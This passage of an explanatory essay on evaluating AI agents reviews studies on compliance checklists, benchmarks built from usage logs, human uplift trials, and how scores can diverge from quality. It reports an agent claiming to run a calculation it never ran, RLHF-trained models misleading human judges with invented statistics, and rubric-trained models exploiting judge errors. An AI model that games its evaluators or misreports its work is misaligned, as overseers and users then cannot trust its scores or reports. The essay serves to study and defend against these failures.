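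Their method adds a list of yes-or-no questions to each task, covering the steps a recommended procedure requires. A model judge reads the whole trajectory, including every tool call, and answers the questions. The compliance score is the share of yes answers, and evaluators can give risky steps more weight. In one task, the agent had to find how many points Formula 1 drivers over 28 had scored in a particular race. The 12 questions for that task included whether the agent had looked up the race calendar, named the right drivers and used code to add up the points.

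| Model | Weighted compliance, out of 100 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | Right |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 97 | Wrong |
| o3-mini | 25 | Wrong |

GPT-4.1 added up the points without running code. GPT-4.1-mini followed the procedure almost perfectly but picked the wrong drivers. The o3-mini agent never checked the calendar, chose the wrong race and claimed to run the calculation but didn't. Gritta and colleagues tested these three older models on only 20 questions, all with definite answers, so the study mainly demonstrates the method. The GPT-4.1 judge matched human annotations on 94–99% of the checks.

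GPT-4.1 lost points for a sum it got right, and a long checklist of such steps would penalise many harmless shortcuts. The consultancy can avoid this by asking how each departure from the procedure would affect the next memo or other people.

| How the agent found the rent figure | How the firm counts it |
|---|---|
| In a newer official survey than the one the firm expected | In full |
| From memory, citing the survey without opening it | As a correct figure, but not as evidence that the agent can research rents |
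| In another client's confidential folder | As a failure, however good the memo is |

The confidentiality rule protects the other client, who gains nothing from the bakery getting good advice. The figure from memory harms nobody this time, but it may be wrong next time. Suppose A writes 20 memos. It opens the source for ten and gets the rent right in all of them, then relies on memory for the other ten and gets it right in eight. If a new survey changes every figure, only the ten memos for which A opens the source will still be right, and its score will fall from 90% to 50%. The firm can test for this in advance by changing the figures in a copy of the survey.

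### Trace2Eval: a benchmark built from records of use

Following live work is slow, and no two agents get exactly the same request. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) describe a way to turn past use into tasks that any coding agent can repeat. They started with about 20,000 anonymised sessions between people and coding agents from June and July 2026, of which 14,603 concerned code.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled each session by the type and setting of the task, the technical field and the user's role. An algorithm then chose 300 sessions with a similar mix of labels. Bug fixing made up 13.8% of the coding sessions with a task label and 13.9% of the labelled sessions among the 300, compared with 67.4% of the tasks in three versions of SWE-bench combined.

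Each of the 300 tasks then received five automated votes on whether to keep it, and people decided the close cases. This removed trivial edits, duplicates, and requests that depended on private data or internal systems, leaving 129 tasks. This second stage was also meant to preserve the mix, but the published comparison with real traffic covers the 300, not the final 129. Because the filter favoured tasks hard enough to distinguish between agents, a score on the 129 doesn't show how often an agent succeeds at ordinary requests.

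The records contain what the original agent saw, not a full copy of the user's computer, so Shi and colleagues had agents running Claude Opus 4.6 rebuild the starting point.

1. One agent recovers the files that appear in the record, undoes later changes to them and leaves out files that the original agent created.
2. Other agents fill the gaps. They download public data where they can, and otherwise write plausible contents that fit the surrounding files.
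3. Another agent checks the rebuilt folder, and people review it.
4. A further agent rebuilds the software environment as it was at the start. If the user installed a program halfway through, it must be missing until then.
5. The system repeats the original agent's tool calls in order and compares the results with the record. Agents repair what differs and try again, typically up to three times, before people check the outcome.

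In a trial, human reviewers accepted 38 of 46 rebuilt folders, or 82.6%, with a 95% interval from 69% to 91%. Counting another 11 folders that needed rebuilding but were not among the 46 as failures would lower the rate to 67%. In a separate trial of 143 cases, 132 reached the replay stage. Their average agreement with the original results was 0.9175, where 1 is identical, and 119 scored at least 0.8.

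Replay tests only the parts of the computer that the original agent used. A new agent that takes different steps may open an empty placeholder or a file whose contents a model invented. Opus 4.6 also judged the replays of its own reconstructions. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks still lacked essential files after human checks, which could make a capable agent fail.

### Eleven qualities, first for people and then for a judge

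To score the resulting software, Shi and colleagues studied the reasons people had given for preferring one piece of coding work to another. Experts turned these reasons into 11 dimensions, each graded 0, 1 or 2, and set their weights.

| Group | Dimensions and weights |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, 50% | Requested functions 22.5%, whether the code runs 20%, genuine data 7.5% |
| Code quality, 35% | Robustness 10%, readability 7.5%, architecture 7.5%, efficiency 5%, cost of repair 5% |
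| User experience, 15% | Interface 7.5%, presentation of information 5%, useful extras 2.5% |

Two experienced developers graded the same work independently, and the team revised the descriptions of the grades until the two agreed more closely. A third developer then read both sets of grades and reasons, inspected the work and set the reference grades. The team next gave the human rubric to a model judge. It disagreed with people too often, so the team added instructions on what evidence to inspect and how serious a fault had to be to count. They kept the dimensions, weights and human grades fixed. The judge reads the code and runs the software, because a button can exist in the code and still do nothing.

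The final comparison used 56 pieces of work. The judge matched the reference 93.0% of the time on whether a dimension deserved more than a 0, and people matched it 92.9% of the time. But on the exact grades, the judge's chance-corrected agreement with the reference was only 0.173, compared with 0.542 for people. The 0.542 overstates people's agreement, because the third developer had seen their grades. When grades were compared directly, agreement was 0.341 between two people and 0.144 between the judge and a person. The judge is therefore better suited to finding unusable work than to ranking good work. Its agreement on new work could also be lower, because the researchers had adjusted its instructions to match the human reference.

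Cost of repair is the dimension closest to the consultancy's correction time. When two people estimated it from the finished software, their agreement was 0.160, and the judge's agreement with the reference was 0.013. These figures suggest that estimates are a poor substitute for timing an actual repair, although timing is slower.

Shi and colleagues also gave agents feedback based on the rubric and let them revise. Scores rose by 10.05 points on average across 19 combinations of model and harness. The feedback and the revised scores were based on the same rubric, which likely explains some of the rise, but repeating the original request without feedback helped less. DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the Claude Code harness gained the most, from 76.85 to 96.13, yet its score fell on 31 of the 129 tasks.

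The benchmark condenses each session into a single request, so it keeps the user's files but not the conversation. It can't measure whether an agent asked a useful question or how often the user had to correct it. To measure those, an evaluator has to go back to the original sessions.

### How companies check the agents they use

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied what teams do once an agent is in use. They surveyed 306 practitioners, focusing on 86 systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed the teams behind 20 systems.

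Of the 31 practitioners who answered the question about evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check the output, 52% used model judges and 42% used fixed rules. With so few respondents, the 74% is uncertain by about 15 points either way. That figure also includes informal checks, such as an engineer approving an agent's suggestion before acting on it, even if nobody records the verdict.

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring, and trials that compared two versions of the agent. Some said their clients' needs differed too much for a common test. Others got feedback too late. One team, whose agent handled insurance approvals, learned of mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients.

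All the interviewed teams that used a model judge combined it with human review. In some teams, the judge gave each output a confidence score, experts read those with low scores, and people also checked a random sample of the rest. Suppose the consultancy's judge gives low scores to 120 of 600 memos. Partners read those and a random 48 of the other 480, because without that sample the firm couldn't estimate how many of the 480 are faulty. They find faults in three of the 48. That suggests about 30 faulty memos among the 480, though the true number could plausibly be from 6 to 83.

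The study ran from April to November 2025, and Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks. They present the study as evidence of how teams work, not as a measure of how common each practice is. Agents have improved considerably since then, so companies may now check less of their output.

### Randomised studies of people working with AI

Human checks don't show whether people would have done better without the agent. The most direct way to find out is to randomly assign who uses AI, or on which tasks. METR did this from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed it had made them faster. The result is out of date because it concerns tools from early 2025, but it is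 still a good reason not to measure time savings by asking people.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger.

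The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time on five of them and doesn't help with the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer holds back four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving will be only 8%.

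Agents also made time harder to record, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work, such as the amount of documentation or tests, depended on whether they could use AI.

METR's pilot from November 2026 avoids several of these problems because all participants had to speed up the same program and all had AI, either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work, compared with eight for those with Opus 4.6, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

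That figure compares two models on one task, so it doesn't measure the benefit of AI over no AI. Counting only active human time makes sense if people's hours are the main cost, but it could favour a model that runs unattended for a long time. A consultancy with an urgent client would need to record the total time as well. It would also need blinded raters to decide when two memos were equally good, whereas METR could simply time the program.

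Measuring agents on fixed tasks has another limit, because people who use agents often change what they do. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, from May 2026, METR distinguishes AI's effect on old tasks, on new tasks and on the value of the work. Suppose agents let the consultancy add a 30-page appendix to every memo in ten minutes instead of two days. Each appendix takes much less time, but the firm rarely wrote them before and clients may not read them. In a METR survey from the same month, 349 technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, though METR sees reasons to doubt that the increase was so large.

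### Advertisements made by people and agents

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) studied the quality of joint work and how people produced it. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could write, edit, choose pictures and send messages in a shared workspace, but only people could submit an advertisement. Independent raters judged the text, the images and how likely people were to click. The researchers then ran the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared about five million times.

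Teams of one person and an agent made 50% more advertisements per worker than pairs of people. If only people count as workers, the human pairs still made more in total, since two people at the normal rate produce more than one person at 1.5 times that rate. Raters preferred the text from teams with an agent and the images from human pairs. On X, the two groups' advertisements performed about equally overall. Better text brought more clicks. Better images appeared to lower the cost per click, but the effect was not statistically significant.

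Advertisements from teams with an agent were also more alike. A rater who judges one advertisement at a time can't notice this, so evaluators have to compare an agent's deliverables with each other.

Evaluators also need more than one measure of effort. People who worked with an agent made 73% fewer direct edits to the text but sent 56% more messages, so counting only edits or only messages would lead to opposite conclusions about how much work they did. Ju and Aral also found that, in teams with an agent, messages focused on the task were associated with better advertisements. Since they didn't assign people a style of communication, more capable people may have written such messages more often.

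### What interviews, diaries and observation add

Logs are easy to collect and cover every user, but they don't record why people did what they did. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 scientists. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of requests. The other answers may have been good, or the scientists may have checked them elsewhere or ignored them.

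Logs also leave out work that people never gave to the agent. METR's *Notes* describe an attempt to estimate an upper limit on productivity from 5,305 records of METR staff using Claude Code. People probably give agents the most suitable tasks, so these records are a poor guide to the rest of their work.

Suppose the consultancy's log shows that a partner approved a memo four minutes after opening it. In an interview, she might explain that she trusts this agent on market updates, or that the client was waiting on the phone. An observer might see her print the memo and spend half an hour on it with a pencil. The log is the same in all three cases, but she checked the memo properly only in the last.

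Interviews are useful for finding problems that nobody thought to record. METR learned from its developers that they were holding back tasks, and Pan and colleagues learned from interviews why so many teams had no benchmark. But people forget, and those who misjudged their own speed in METR's first trial could misjudge it in an interview too. The consultancy should take times from its logs and use interviews to ask about reasons and events.

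A short diary reduces the reliance on memory. When approving a memo, the partner could note what she checked, what she changed and whether she would have commissioned the memo without an agent. One developer in METR's first trial wrote a report on each of 19 pieces of work. Such notes take effort, so the firm might ask for them on only every fifth memo.

A partner may check more carefully than usual while someone is watching, so the firm should compare how long she spends checking on observed and ordinary days. It should also contact clients a month or two later to find out what they did with the advice, since neither the partner nor the log can show this.

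### Should evaluators test people and AI together?

Most agents work with people, which is the case for testing agents and people together. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation sets for employees. That result is useful to a manager who wants to replace an employee, but it doesn't show how much the models would help one. Testing agents alone also gives developers little reason to make them ask better questions, explain their work more clearly or cite sources that are easy to check. As with agents A and B, the agent that writes better drafts may not save people the most work.

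The main objection to a joint score is that it depends on the person as well as the agent. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) provides some evidence for this. In the study, 1,258 people worked with agents that had been given randomly chosen personality traits, and raters judged the resulting 7,266 advertisements. The study examined how the results depended on the match between the agent's traits and the person's. If the match matters, the same agent can score differently with a different group of people. In this invented example, the consultants' experience also matters.

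| Usable memos | New consultants | Experienced consultants |
|---|---|---|
| With agent A | 85% | 90% |
| With agent B | 75% | 96% |

If the firm gave A to its experienced consultants and B to its new ones, A would appear to lead by 15 points. When each agent is used by equal numbers of new and experienced consultants, A averages 87.5% and B 85.5%. Random assignment within each group makes the comparison fair, but the firm should still report the groups separately, because the better agent depends on who will use it.

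Scores for memos that a consultant and an agent produce together can't show what the agent can do without help. A careful consultant may fix every mistake and make a weak agent look strong, which would be dangerous if the firm later sent out the agent's memos unread. The firm can score the agent's unedited drafts alongside memos from consultants working alone and from consultants working with the agent. Comparing the three shows whether the agent helps and how much of the quality depends on the consultant's corrections.

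Such tests are expensive, and new models appear every few months. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the cost at roughly $10,000 for each new model, based on 50 programming tasks that each take a person with AI about an hour. Using two or three engineers per task, as the post suggests, would double or triple that cost, and specialists could cost ten times as much. The consultancy could therefore test every new version of an agent without consultants and bring them in only when it is seriously considering a switch.

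## Testing whether high scores mean good work

Raters can agree with each other, and a model judge can match them, even when they all give higher scores to worse work. Judges have limited time, so they rely partly on features that usually accompany good work, such as length, neat charts and a confident tone. These features are fairly reliable signs of quality until somebody starts adjusting an agent to raise its scores, because adding a table is easier than improving a report's advice and may raise the score just as much.

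### Features that please judges

Length is the easiest of these features to measure. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had people ask their own questions and choose between two anonymous answers. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that produced a winner. It won 57% when the answers were nearly the same length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Some of the longer answers may have deserved to win, as in the length-reversal test with lawyers.

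Annotators don't always prefer longer responses. In *SocialArena* (2026), where annotators judged role-playing and had to justify every choice, the winner was longer in only 51% of comparisons. The median difference in length was only three tokens, though, so this is weak evidence about how they would judge responses of very different lengths.

People may prefer a polished report to a more accurate one. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang et al., 2026) collected 2,038 votes from people who submitted their own data and compared two complete reports on it. Reports with more charts and tables won more often, even after the researchers controlled for which models had written them. Three model judges also voted on 500 of the pairs. In 37 pairs, they agreed that one report had better charts and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of these (40.5%), while the judges chose it in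 68% to 78%. The judges had an advantage because they had also decided which report was more correct. The users' result is statistically compatible with an even split, but it gives no sign that correctness mattered more to them than charts.

Tone can also affect which answer people prefer, and it is harder to count. Suppose the bakery's owner already wants a second shop. One memo praises the "bold, well-timed plan", states without qualification that rents rose 11% and recommends going ahead. Another says that the figures conflict and suggests waiting. The owner may prefer the first memo because it is flattering, sounds certain and fits their expectations, and they have little reason to check a figure that supports the plan. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for comparing models, adds that an answer's opening can influence people's judgement too much and that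 a fast reply may seem more reliable than a slow one.

### Ratings that follow expectations

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested the effect of expectations by describing the same models in different ways. Each of 162 participants in the US saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, then worked with one of six GPT or Claude models. For a third of them, the page described the model they actually used. For the others, it described a stronger or weaker model from the same family, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5.

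Participants then spent at least five minutes on each of three tasks: recreating a picture with an image generator, writing to an employer about a sales job, and inventing funny phrases to fit given initials. They rated the model before and after the tasks, and GPT-5 scored the work they submitted.

Before using the model, people who had seen a description that overstated its abilities rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those whose description understated them. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. The descriptions had no clear effect on the quality of the work, which depended on the actual model.

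The table shows how strongly three measures predicted the change in a person's rating. A value of 0.5 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on a measure changed their rating by half a standard deviation more.

| Predictor | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
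| Gain in confidence at working with it | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither value for quality differs reliably from zero, but the contrast may be overstated. The same person gave both the ratings and the answers about expectations in one session, so a good mood could have raised both. GPT-5's quality scores were also noisy, and noise can hide a real relationship. Those scores correlated with human raters' scores at about 0.30, as the raters' scores did with one another.

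Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to public leaderboards, but those normally hide the models' names until after the vote. The study applies more directly to satisfaction surveys and to trials in which staff know which agent they are using. If the consultancy introduces agent B as its "new premium assistant", part of B's rating will reflect that description. Giving both agents neutral names would avoid this.

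### Training on approval

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the first model is then trained to raise the predicted approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes answers better or only more convincing.

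"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" trained small models, now long out of date, to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. It tried two training signals for the questions, one based on general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on judgements of arguments about such texts. For the programs, the signal was whether the code passed two simple tests. Forty-five people then judged the models' work from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

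| Task and training signal | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

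*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) later found serious problems in the training. The model that predicted approval never saw the text a question was about, and the model being trained saw too little of the text to work out the answer in about 87% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, training on general preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two conditions. The original team told them that it had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators often lack the full context too.

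The 2024 experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but better evidence of what can happen when a model can't find the right answer and its judge can't check it. Raters who mark research memos without opening the sources are in a similar position to that judge.

### Training against a rubric

A rubric should be harder to satisfy than a hurried reader, but training against one can also go wrong. In this kind of training, a model judge checks each answer against the rubric's criteria, and the points become the training signal. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on medical and science questions and had three stronger models recheck the judge's verdicts.

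With a weak judge, the model increasingly earned points by exploiting the judge's mistakes, for example by meeting half of a two-part criterion. Early in the medical training, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a better judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Using stronger models as judges did not make up for gaps in the rubric. When the three stronger models used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% concerned errors or unwanted content.

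*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar reversal. Training raised a small model's score on detailed medical criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on doctor-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the model wrote over 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that prompt, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in text.

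Length alone did not explain the decline, since cutting the answers by 42% left the score on the doctors' criteria unchanged. The bigger problem was that answers could make up for a missed decision with easy points. When the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave points only if an answer met a whole group, they recovered about a third of the loss. The consultancy's rule that a memo must meet all four conditions to pass works the same way.

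Both studies relied almost entirely on models as judges, and they tested answers to questions rather than agents' deliverables. Training against a rubric also isn't always harmful. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, judges without a rubric nearly always preferred the trained model on writing tasks.

### Why pressure weakens a measure

People often call this problem Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The problem can occur without training. Suppose agent A's developer writes 20 versions of its instructions, scores each one's memos with the consultancy's rubric and keeps the best. That version scores 12 points higher than the average version on a 100-point scale. But in a blind test, clients accept 81% of its memos and 80% of the average version's.

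If the scores of the 20 versions have a standard deviation of 6.4 points, the top scorer will be about 12 points above average. Its lead comes from better advice, features that only the rubric rewards, and luck with particular requests. On average, each contributes to the lead in proportion to its share of the variance in scores. If better advice accounts for a twelfth of the variance, rubric-only features for seven twelfths and luck for a third, then better advice contributes 1 point, rubric-only features 7 and luck 4.

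A rubric that separates good agents from bad ones can be a poor guide for fine-tuning one of them. The same rubric could have looked valid when the firm compared agents from different developers, because the quality of their advice varied much more. If the variance in quality was 100 in that comparison, instead of 3.4, and the variance from everything else was also 38, rubric scores had a correlation of √(100 / 138) = 0.85 with the quality of advice. Among the 20 versions of agent A, the correlation is only √(3.4 / 41.4) = 0.29.

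Choosing the highest-scoring answer tends to improve the advice slightly. Training a model to score higher can make the advice worse, as in the medical studies, because the material the model adds to earn points can displace what the reader needs or make it hard to find.

### Public preference leaderboards

Public leaderboards put this kind of pressure on voters' preferences. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, anyone can ask a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote. A high rank attracts press coverage and customers, so developers have a strong reason to aim for one.

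*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million comparisons covering 243 models and found that a few companies had tested many private versions of a model and were free to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Large companies' models also appeared in more comparisons, which gave those companies more data on what voters ask and like. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third.

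When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They called for Chatbot Arena to publish every score, limit private versions and show models to voters more evenly. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that any developer may test private versions, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It calculated that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 51.6%. It expects this advantage to disappear as new votes arrive. It also objected that ArenaHard uses a model judge and no human votes. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, the company, now called Arena, planned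 to mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

New votes remove the 4 points that came from luck in the consultancy's example, but not the 7 points from features that please judges, because new voters probably like the same features. According to Surge AI, Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for the leaderboard, and that version answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis. Surge AI also disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it checked, but it is a data vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, and its own verdicts could be wrong.

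Arena now adjusts its ratings for style by default. It adds terms to the Bradley-Terry model for differences in length, headers, lists and bold text, and estimates from the votes how much each one helps an answer win. The adjusted rating predicts which model would win if the two answers had the same style. When Huang, Wang and colleagues applied this method in RSI Arena, a 21-point gap between the top two models disappeared. The adjustment can take away credit that a longer answer deserves, and it doesn't correct for flattery or false confidence.

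RSI Arena also directly tested the effect of tuning models to voters. Ten AI agents that had each trained a model were given the votes on it and three days to improve it. Measured against a fixed reference model, eight of the ten models rose in style-adjusted rating, but the rating changes were unrelated to changes on capability benchmarks. The median answer of the model that gained most grew from 61 tokens to 508. Another model gained 98 points with answers of about the same length as before. Voters may have noticed real improvements that the benchmarks missed, or the agents may have learned the voters' tastes, and the votes alone aren't enough to tell which.

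### Tests to run after scoring

The consultancy can run the following tests on the version of agent A that gained 12 points.

| Test | Result that supports the score | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Plant one serious error in each of 20 good memos | Scores fall sharply | Most scores hardly change |
| Have an editor bring both versions' memos to equal length without removing facts | The new version keeps its lead | The lead disappears |
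| Reword memos in a plainer, less confident tone | Scores stay the same | Scores fall with the confidence |
| Give raters more time and the results of a fact check | Most verdicts stand | Raters now reject many memos they had accepted |
| Ask people who haven't seen the rubric to compare old and new memos | They prefer the new ones | They see no difference or prefer the old ones |
| Score the memos on criteria the developer never saw | These scores rise too | Only the known criteria improve |
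| Record rework and reuse over the next 60 days | High-scoring memos need less rework, and clients use them more | Scores and outcomes are unrelated |

Some of these tests can expose a weak rubric before anyone uses it to train a model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Rewording an answer changed its score by about one point. Naming an extra item without analysing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation removed only 0.9. A developer could have predicted from these figures that training would encourage the model to name extra items without analysing them.

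The second judge should be of a different kind from the first, since two similar models may miss the same flaws. The size of the gap between their scores means little, because one judge may just be stricter. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends checking instead whether both judges' scores move in the same direction. If one judge's scores rise while the other's fall, a constant difference in strictness can't be the cause.

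The firm should also look at the scores for each criterion, alongside the total. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that some aspects of quality steadily worsened during training while the total score rose. Averages can hide such a decline, as GPT-5's average did in Huang and colleagues' study of emotional support.

Later outcomes are closest to what the firm cares about, but they take months and depend on more than the memo. They are also imprecise. With 200 memos from each version, the margin of error on the difference in client acceptance is about 8 percentage points, so the firm could not distinguish a one-point gain from no gain, but it could rule out a 12-point gain.

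Suppose the new version's lead shrinks from 12 points to 8 on fresh requests and to 1 on the held-back criteria. The 4 points lost on fresh requests were luck. Most of the remaining 8 come from features that the known criteria reward, so the firm should rewrite those criteria before the developer tunes the agent again. If the firm shows the developer the held-back criteria to explain the result, it will need new ones for the next test.
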